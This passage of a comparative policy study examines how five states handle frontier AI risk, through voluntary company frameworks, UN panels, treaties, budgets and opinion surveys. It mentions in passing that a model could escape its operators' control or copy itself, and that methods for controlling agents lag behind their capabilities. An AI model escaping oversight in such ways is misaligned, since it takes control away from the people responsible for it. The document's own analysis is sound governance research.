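Naver published its framework early, in June 2024. It covers both loss of control and misuse, and provides for a review every three months, or sooner if a model's performance has increased sixfold. Samsung was not on METR's list.

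The promises about behaviour have held up less well. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety report until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. The Seoul text contains no such exception. A company could defend the exception as realistic, but if every developer kept one, a single reckless company could lower standards for all of them.

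The main weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds, so it can respond to a dangerous model by moving the threshold and still claim to have kept its commitment.

The EU's AI Act now covers much of what companies pledged voluntarily, and California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework. But no Korean model is known to have come near the compute threshold in South Korea's safety rules, so the voluntary pledge still covers Naver and Samsung models that those rules do not.

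### Two panels and a dialogue

Israel, South Korea and Singapore have nominees on the International AI Safety Report's expert panel. Estonia relies on the EU's nominee, and Taiwan has no one on the panel. The panel advises on the report's content but does not write it. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, members also agree to promote the findings in their own countries.

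The UN set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists Juho Kim of South Korea, Lior Rokach of Israel and Leslie Teo of Singapore among its members. The panel has no Estonian member, though it includes a Latvian and a Finn. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

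The United States objected that the UN's scientific panel on AI was an overreach by the organization and forced a vote on the panel's members. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Israel and South Korea joined an EU statement welcoming the panel. Israel does not simply follow the American line. It sided with Washington against the 2025 resolution on military AI but welcomed the scientific panel, which does not threaten its weapons.

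The panel's first report came out in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the panel's finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles about every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling agents lag behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that the panel has not shown how it secures its independence. That criticism is fair, because the panel's members come from a list the UN secretary-general drew up, but it does not make the findings wrong.

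Governments discussed the report at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Estonia's most prominent role was at this meeting, which its UN ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired with Egriselda López of El Salvador. The UN's telecommunications agency quotes Tammsaar calling for "safety by design and meaningful human oversight" (ITU, 2026), which goes further than anything in the Eesti.ai announcements.

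The meeting covered much more than safety. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) reports delegations from 163 countries and lists the recurring themes as unequal access, capacity, human rights, children and cooperation. Tanner and colleagues report that most groups ranked safety first in the consultations beforehand, and only governments ranked building capacity first. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

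### A treaty about rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Israel, the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and the EU's signature covers Estonia. South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan did not take part in the negotiations and have not signed.

Governments that ratify the convention must ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout its use. They have to assess risks, give people ways to complain, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. These duties apply fully to public bodies and to companies acting for them. Each government can choose whether to apply the same duties to other companies or take different measures. The convention exempts defence and activities that protect national security.

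A government could use the risk assessments to check for loss of control, since a model that escaped its operators' control could harm rights on a huge scale. But the convention does not mention frontier models and has no inspectors or penalties, so it adds little for Israel on long-term AI risk. Unlike with the other bodies, the two states that cooperate most on safety have stayed out of this treaty, which is the only binding one.

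### What a seat shows

South Korea became a founding member of the International Network six months before it opened an institute, while Singapore designated an existing research centre as its institute. Both countries gained membership by attending the leaders' session in Seoul. At first, membership showed only that they had good relations with Washington and London and were willing to join.

The work since then is better evidence of commitment. The joint test on data leaks had eight authors, four of them from the Korean institute, which had only six technical evaluators in September. Using so much staff time indicates that the government wanted more than a symbolic role. But the test concerned leaks of private data, so it shows more commitment to AI testing than to preventing catastrophe.

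Through the EU, Estonia has some access to expertise it could not easily afford. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyberattack tests in the third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). EU countries can also hold their own seats, as France does, but Estonia would first need an institute with something to contribute. The Institute of the Estonian Language's work on testing models could be a start.

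Estonia, through Tammsaar, is one of two smaller countries chosen for a role in Geneva. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes that choice as an effort to move attention away from the usual Western powers. Estonia and Singapore also sit on the AI for Good Global Commission, which brings leaders together with technology executives. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, which is unrelated to loss of control over AI.

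Israel's absence from the International Network is harder to explain. The Innovation Authority's draft strategy mentions Israeli participation in the network of safety institutes, but AISI's July 2026 list of members does not include Israel. The draft may refer to informal contacts or to the ministers' statement in Seoul.

Israel has no institute of its own and did not sign the leaders' statement on safety science from which the Network grew. Neither fact is enough to explain its absence from the Network, since Kenya joined without having signed the statement. The Israeli government has not publicly said whether it asked to join, declined an invitation or never received one, so its absence doesn't show that it deliberately rejected safety work.

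Taiwan's case is clearer because its diplomatic status keeps it out of the UN bodies and the summits. Its absence therefore doesn't show how concerned it is about AI risk. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, went further than most ministers in May 2023 by signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tang's ministry also worked that year with the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, on public meetings about how AI should behave.

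Taiwan still has other channels. It belongs to the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC, which held a meeting of digital and AI ministers in July 2026, and it supported the principles of Pax Silica in a separate joint statement. Its evaluation centre can also read the Network's guide and download the British and Singaporean testing software, Inspect and Moonshot, without needing permission.

Taiwan cannot download the most sensitive material. In a paper for the Network, Canada's institute argued for openness about testing methods but advised withholding dangerous details, such as test questions on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. Members can share these privately. Exclusion therefore hinders Taiwan's centre most on catastrophic misuse, where it has the most to learn, and least on ordinary product testing.

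## Do threats or technology industries explain the differences?

Neither military threat nor the technology industry explains much of the difference in how the five governments treat frontier AI, although threat is associated with opposition to binding limits on autonomous weapons. Diplomatic exclusion keeps Taiwan out of most international safety work. The other four states can take part, directly or through the EU, but do very different amounts.

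### The five answers side by side

| State | Names loss of control or catastrophic misuse? | Who is responsible? | Money for safety | Binding duty on frontier developers? | International safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Not in its AI plans | No office has the task | No published figure | No | Signed two summit warnings; not in the International Network |
| Estonia | Only in EU rules | European Commission | No published figure | Yes, from the EU | Mostly through the EU; co-chaired a UN dialogue |
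| Taiwan | Yes, in its 2026 risk framework | Digital ministry and sector authorities | No published figure | No | Shut out of summits and UN bodies |
| South Korea | Loss of control, in non-binding guidelines | Science ministry, with a safety institute | 27.4 billion won planned for 2027, including other work | Yes, but generally no fines until at least January 2027 | Hosted a summit; runs joint tests |
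| Singapore | Not in its strategy, but in ministers' speeches | IMDA, with a safety institute | About S$10 million a year, including other work | No | Hosted two research meetings; runs joint tests; proposed a UN convention |

Israel and Singapore fit the theory that countries under military threat pay less attention to distant risks. Taiwan does not, because its digital ministry lists the dangers of AI more fully than Singapore's national strategy does. South Korea also fits poorly, since it faces a nuclear-armed enemy yet is the only one of the five whose own laws impose duties on frontier developers. The opposite theory, that threatened countries are more alert to disaster, fits even less well, because it would make Israel one of the most concerned of the five.

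The strength of a state's technology sector explains the differences no better than threats do. In an Israel Innovation Authority chart based on OECD data, Israel spends the largest share of GDP on civilian research, followed by South Korea, Taiwan and Japan. Israel has no frontier rules, South Korea has legal duties with small fines, Taiwan has a list of dangers but no duties, and Japan has a law without penalties. Estonia spends less than the OECD average but is subject to the strictest rules of all.

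A single score for "concern about AI risk" would hide how much each state's results vary from column to column. Taiwan does well on naming the danger but badly on duties. Singapore imposes no duties either, but it does more internationally than the other four. Which state came first would depend on how the columns were weighted.

### Safety money and defence money

The next table uses the closest published figures to divide AI safety spending by public AI spending, and public AI spending by defence spending.

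| State | AI safety ÷ public AI | Public AI ÷ defence |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Safety figure unpublished | NIS 3 billion ÷ NIS 165 billion = 1.8% |
| Estonia | Safety figure unpublished | €28.3 million ÷ €2,397 million = 1.2% |
| Taiwan | Safety figure unpublished | No comparable AI total |
| South Korea | 27.4 billion won ÷ 9,421 billion won = 0.3% (2027) | 5,100 billion won ÷ 66,000 billion won = 7.7% (2026) |
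| Singapore | S$10 million ÷ S$200 million = 5% | S$200 million ÷ S$23,400 million = 0.9% |

Israel's AI figure is the highest press estimate for 2026. Its defence figure converts SIPRI's total for 2025, just over $47.8 billion, at that year's average rate of about 3.45 shekels to the dollar. According to INSS, the older national AI programme had about NIS 1 billion for 2021 to 2027, or about NIS 143 million a year. Using that sum instead would make the ratio of AI to defence spending 0.09%. Estonia's AI figure is a third of its three-year civilian AI plan and leaves out Eesti.ai, which had no published total by May. South Korea's AI figure covers only the science ministry. The whole government planned to spend about 10 trillion won on AI in 2026, which would raise the ratio to around 15%.

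Taiwan's chip programme averages NT$30 billion a year, equivalent to 3.2% of planned defence spending in 2026, but most of that money is for semiconductors. Counting it all as AI spending would make Taiwan look far more committed to AI than the evidence supports.

Singapore's safety share is 17 times South Korea's partly because the two AI budgets cover different things. South Korea's includes 3.85 trillion won for a single purchase of chips, while Singapore's covers only research and the training of researchers. Without the chips, South Korea's share rises to 0.5%. Safety spending per resident is a fairer comparison, at about US$1.30 a year in Singapore (US$7.8 million for 6 million people) and US$0.37 in South Korea (US$19 million for 52 million people).

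Singapore, which has no declared enemy, spends about three and a half times as much per person on AI safety as South Korea, which faces North Korea. This is the best budget evidence that threats crowd out safety work, but it is weak. It covers only two states, and both sums also pay for other things, such as digital identity in Singapore and action against deepfakes in South Korea.

The second ratio is flawed because a threatened state spends more on defence, which lowers its ratio even if it also spends heavily on AI. Dividing public AI spending by population avoids this. On the same figures, South Korea spends about US$68 per person, and Singapore and Estonia each spend around US$25. Israel's figure could be anywhere from US$4 to US$87, depending on which budget is right.

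Taylor's theory that outside enemies make governments pay for technology would explain South Korea's total, and perhaps Israel's. Estonia, which borders Russia, is an exception. Even where threats increase funding for AI, there is no sign that they increase funding for AI safety.

### Three pairs of states

John Stuart Mill set out the logic of paired comparison in *A System of Logic* (1843). If two cases have different outcomes but are alike in every other respect except one, that difference must be connected to the outcomes. No two countries are that similar, so comparing pairs is better for ruling out simple explanations than for proving one.

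Israel and South Korea both face armed enemies, rely on American protection and lead the OECD in research spending. Yet South Korea placed legal duties on frontier developers and Israel did not, so threats and a strong technology industry together do not determine whether a country imposes such duties.

The cost to local companies is not a good explanation either, because Israel could copy South Korea's high compute threshold without burdening many Israeli firms. The Innovation Authority's fear of driving away multinationals is more plausible, though South Korea also has big foreign technology companies to worry about.

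Political upheaval has repeatedly disrupted Israeli AI plans, but it cannot fully explain the differences between countries. South Korea's Assembly passed its AI Act on 26 December 2024, 12 days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law.

The kind of threat may still matter. South Korea has lived under an armistice since 1953, while Israel has been fighting on several fronts since October 2023. Ministers may find it easier to plan for unfamiliar dangers during a long stand-off than during a war. South Korea had also hosted an AI summit seven months before the vote, so its government had a public promise to keep.

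**South Korea and Taiwan** each have a powerful hostile neighbour and a central place in the chip industry, but most governments recognise only South Korea as a state. This explains why South Korea belongs to the International Network and Taiwan does not. It doesn't explain why Taiwan's law imposes no duties on frontier developers, since Taiwan's legislature could impose them without international recognition.

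Taiwan's officials found the relevant risks in published research and put them in their framework, so a government doesn't have to attend the summits to learn about the danger. Taiwan's exclusion could still have an indirect effect. South Korean ministers signed statements on severe risk alongside their foreign counterparts and then had to show progress, whereas nobody abroad expected Taiwan to report back.

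South Korea has several developers of large language models, while Taiwan mostly makes chips. A legislature may consider regulating model developers sooner if some are based in its country, even if the first version of the law exempts them all in practice.

**Estonia and Singapore** are both small and digitally advanced, but Estonia faces a threat from Russia and gets its AI rules from the EU, while Singapore has no declared enemy and makes its own rules. Their outcomes also differ, since Estonia has binding duties and does little safety work of its own, while Singapore has no binding duties and does a great deal of safety work.

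The threat from Russia cannot explain Estonia's duties under EU rules, because the same rules apply in Portugal and Ireland, which are far from Russia. The reason Estonia does so little beyond those duties is less clear. The government may be preoccupied with defence, or officials may think the EU is already dealing with the problem. A lack of money may also be a reason, since Singapore's economy is more than ten times the size of Estonia's.

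No small EU state has its own seat in the International Network, whether or not it borders Russia, which suggests that leaving the work to the EU matters more than the threat from Russia. That threat is also a weaker explanation for Estonia's approach because Finland, which has a much longer border with Russia and the same EU rules, helped to lead the September declaration on binding oversight of frontier models.

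### Ukraine, Switzerland and Japan

The five states were not a random sample, so the results are worth checking against countries with a different mix of threats and technology industries.

Ukraine faces a greater threat than any of the five countries, and SIPRI put its military spending at 34% of GDP in 2024. Even during a full-scale invasion, its ministers signed the warnings about frontier AI at Bletchley and Seoul. The government was more cautious about regulating AI at home. In October 2023, the digital ministry published a roadmap that offered companies voluntary tools first and put off a law modelled on the EU's AI Act. The ministry's 2024 white paper left defence out of the planned rules.

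This fits the crowding-out theory, but a simpler explanation also fits. Ukraine wants to join the EU, where it would have to apply the AI Act anyway, so writing separate rules for frontier models would be wasted effort. It also has fewer resources for a testing institute than any of the five. Ukraine is therefore good evidence that war does not produce safety policy, but only weak evidence that war prevents it.

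Switzerland is a better test because it is rich, has strong technical universities and spends only about 0.7% of GDP on defence. If threat were the main obstacle, Switzerland should be well ahead. But in February 2025 its government decided against a general AI law, choosing instead to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is about human rights, and to amend laws sector by sector where necessary. Switzerland imposes no duties on frontier developers and is not a member of the International Network.

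Safety and wealth are evidently not enough. Switzerland does resemble Singapore in wanting to be a convenor, and it is due to host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027.

Japan has a larger economy than any of the five, as well as major electronics, robotics and telecommunications companies. It opened an AI safety institute in February 2024, before South Korea did. As chair of the G7 in 2023, it also led the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. The code asks them to look for risks that include chemical and biological weapons and models that copy themselves. But Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, has no fines and asks companies only to cooperate with the government.

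Japan faces China and North Korea as well as having a big technology sector, so its case can't show the effect of industry alone, but it is a useful comparison for South Korea. Both countries have an American alliance, hostile neighbours, a big technology sector and a safety institute in the International Network, yet only South Korea gave frontier developers legal duties. Those shared features therefore can't be enough to produce such a law. Domestic politics, including who drafted the bill and what companies would accept, must explain some of the difference.

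Hosting international meetings correlates with safety work more closely than threats or industry do. Japan, South Korea and Singapore have all hosted major AI safety efforts and have safety institutes. Israel, Estonia, Taiwan and Ukraine have neither hosted such an effort nor opened an institute.

It is less clear whether hosting international meetings leads governments to act on AI safety or the reverse. South Korea opened its institute and passed its law within about seven months of its summit, so hosting may have created pressure to act. Singapore designated its institute a year before the first research meeting, so an existing interest in AI safety probably led the government to host.

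### Does public worry track policy?

Voters might explain what threats and industries do not. Two large surveys cover some of the five states, but neither covers Taiwan.

The first two columns of figures in the table below come from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025). Pew asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes you feel", and how much people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Between January and April 2025, it interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States, an average of about 1,180 per country (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *How People Around the World View AI*, 2025).

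The last two columns come from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). The survey asked how worried people felt when thinking about AI, on a five-point scale, and whether they agreed with four statements about the adequacy of current rules and safeguards, such as "There is adequate regulation of AI". The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports a sample of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, or roughly 1,000 in each. Fieldwork began in November 2024.

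| State | More concerned than excited | Trust own country to regulate AI | Average worry, 2022 and 2024 | Consider current rules adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 21% | 72% | 2.5, then 3.0 | 36% |
| Estonia | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | 2.2, then 2.8 | 47% |
| Taiwan | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | Not surveyed |
| South Korea | 16% | 55% | 2.8, then 3.0 | 37% |
| Singapore | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | 2.6, then 2.9 | 52% |
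| Japan | 28% | 41% | 2.8, then 3.1 | 23% |
| Switzerland | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | No 2022 figure | 47% |

Public worry about AI has no obvious link to policy. South Koreans were the least likely of all 25 nationalities in Pew's study to be mainly concerned about AI, yet South Korea has the law with duties for frontier developers. Israelis were also less concerned than most, but Israel has no such law. Worry rose in 15 of the 17 countries with figures for both years. Estonia and Israel had some of the biggest increases, but their governments' later AI plans contain little about catastrophic risk.

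Public satisfaction with AI rules does not match how much regulation a country has either. Singaporeans were the most likely of these groups to think existing safeguards adequate, although Singapore has no general AI law. Only 24% of Singaporeans knew of any law, regulation or policy on AI, the same share as in Estonia and Switzerland. In South Korea, Israel and Japan, fewer than 17% did. People were probably judging their government in general, or how well AI tools had worked for them, more than any particular law. South Korea's Act passed during the fieldwork and the EU's first duties began only in February 2025, so few people could have noticed the effects of either.

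Newer surveys show that results depend heavily on the wording. Ipsos (2026) found 74% of South Koreans excited about AI, whereas only 22% told Pew they were more excited than concerned. Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so people can report both, as many Singaporeans evidently did (61% were excited and 58% nervous). For its 2025 edition, Ipsos interviewed about 500 people each in South Korea and Singapore, which gives a margin of error of around four percentage points.

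Worrying about AI is also different from worrying about catastrophe. The Melbourne researchers gave people a list of 13 possible harms, from cyberattacks and job losses to bias and environmental damage. The list did not include loss of human control over AI, although "manipulation or harmful use" could include help with weapons. Some people answered about AI in general, and others about generative AI or AI in health care or personnel decisions.

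A Public First poll came closer to the subject by asking about the next five years. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries ranked AI development among their top concerns, ahead of geopolitical rivalries. Singapore is the only one of the five states in that poll, and respondents there who chose "AI development" could have been as worried about job losses as about losing control of AI.

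### How far the measures can be trusted

International AI rankings can credit a government for a document that never became policy. INSS found that Oxford Insights and Stanford University, in their 2024 indices, both treated two Israeli ministries' unapproved principles on AI regulation and ethics as official national policy. INSS attributes all of Israel's apparent improvement to this mistake. Tortoise Media, which publishes a third index, avoided it.

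The Nagel committee wanted Israel to climb about ten places in the Oxford index. Because of the error, Israel had already passed that target before the committee finished its work, without the government doing anything.

Tortoise's index also has limits. INSS notes that it counts things like LinkedIn profiles and popular software projects, and does not adjust for population. On the index's measure of government strategy, Israel rose from 47th in 2023 to 14th in 2025. The Israel Innovation Authority credits public investment and the new AI Directorate, but the cabinet approved the Directorate's programme only in June 2026, so the 2025 ranking could not have reflected its results. A high rank in such an index shows that a government is promoting AI, but not whether it is preparing for AI to go wrong.

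The first column of the pooled table shares this weakness because it records what governments say rather than what they do. Taiwan gets a "yes" for a list that its officials largely adapted from a foreign catalogue, while Israel gets a "no" even though its ministers signed two international warnings. The columns on staff, money and duties are harder to satisfy with a document alone, but they have far more gaps.

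Some of these states keep more secret than others. Israel hides most of its defence budget, Estonia keeps its military AI implementation plan secret, and Taiwan published only a redacted spending plan. The ratio of AI to defence spending leaves out secret military AI, and is probably most understated for Israel. Secret budgets could also include safety work, such as tests of whether a targeting system obeys an order to stop. If they do, the threatened states are more careful than they appear.

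Translation creates another, less obvious problem. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so "AI safety" in an English version of a Taiwanese document may refer to protection from hackers. Hebrew and Korean have separate words for the two ideas, but translators do not always preserve the distinction. Translation can also introduce errors in numbers, as in the ministry press release that gave South Korea's compute threshold as a speed.

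Even with better translations and open budgets, there would still be only five cases. Sorting threat, industry and diplomatic status each into high and low gives eight combinations (2 × 2 × 2), so five states cannot cover them all. A theory can also easily match the cases by chance. A random ordering of the five states would put Singapore first and Israel last one time in 20, and anyone who keeps trying theories will eventually find one that appears to fit.

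The cases are not independent, either. Francis Galton made this objection to comparative research in the 1880s, noting that societies with the same custom may have borrowed it from one another. Some of what looks like a national response to threats or industry is copied from elsewhere. South Korea's compute threshold matches California's, Taiwan's list of dangers follows one from MIT, and Estonia's rules come from the European Union.
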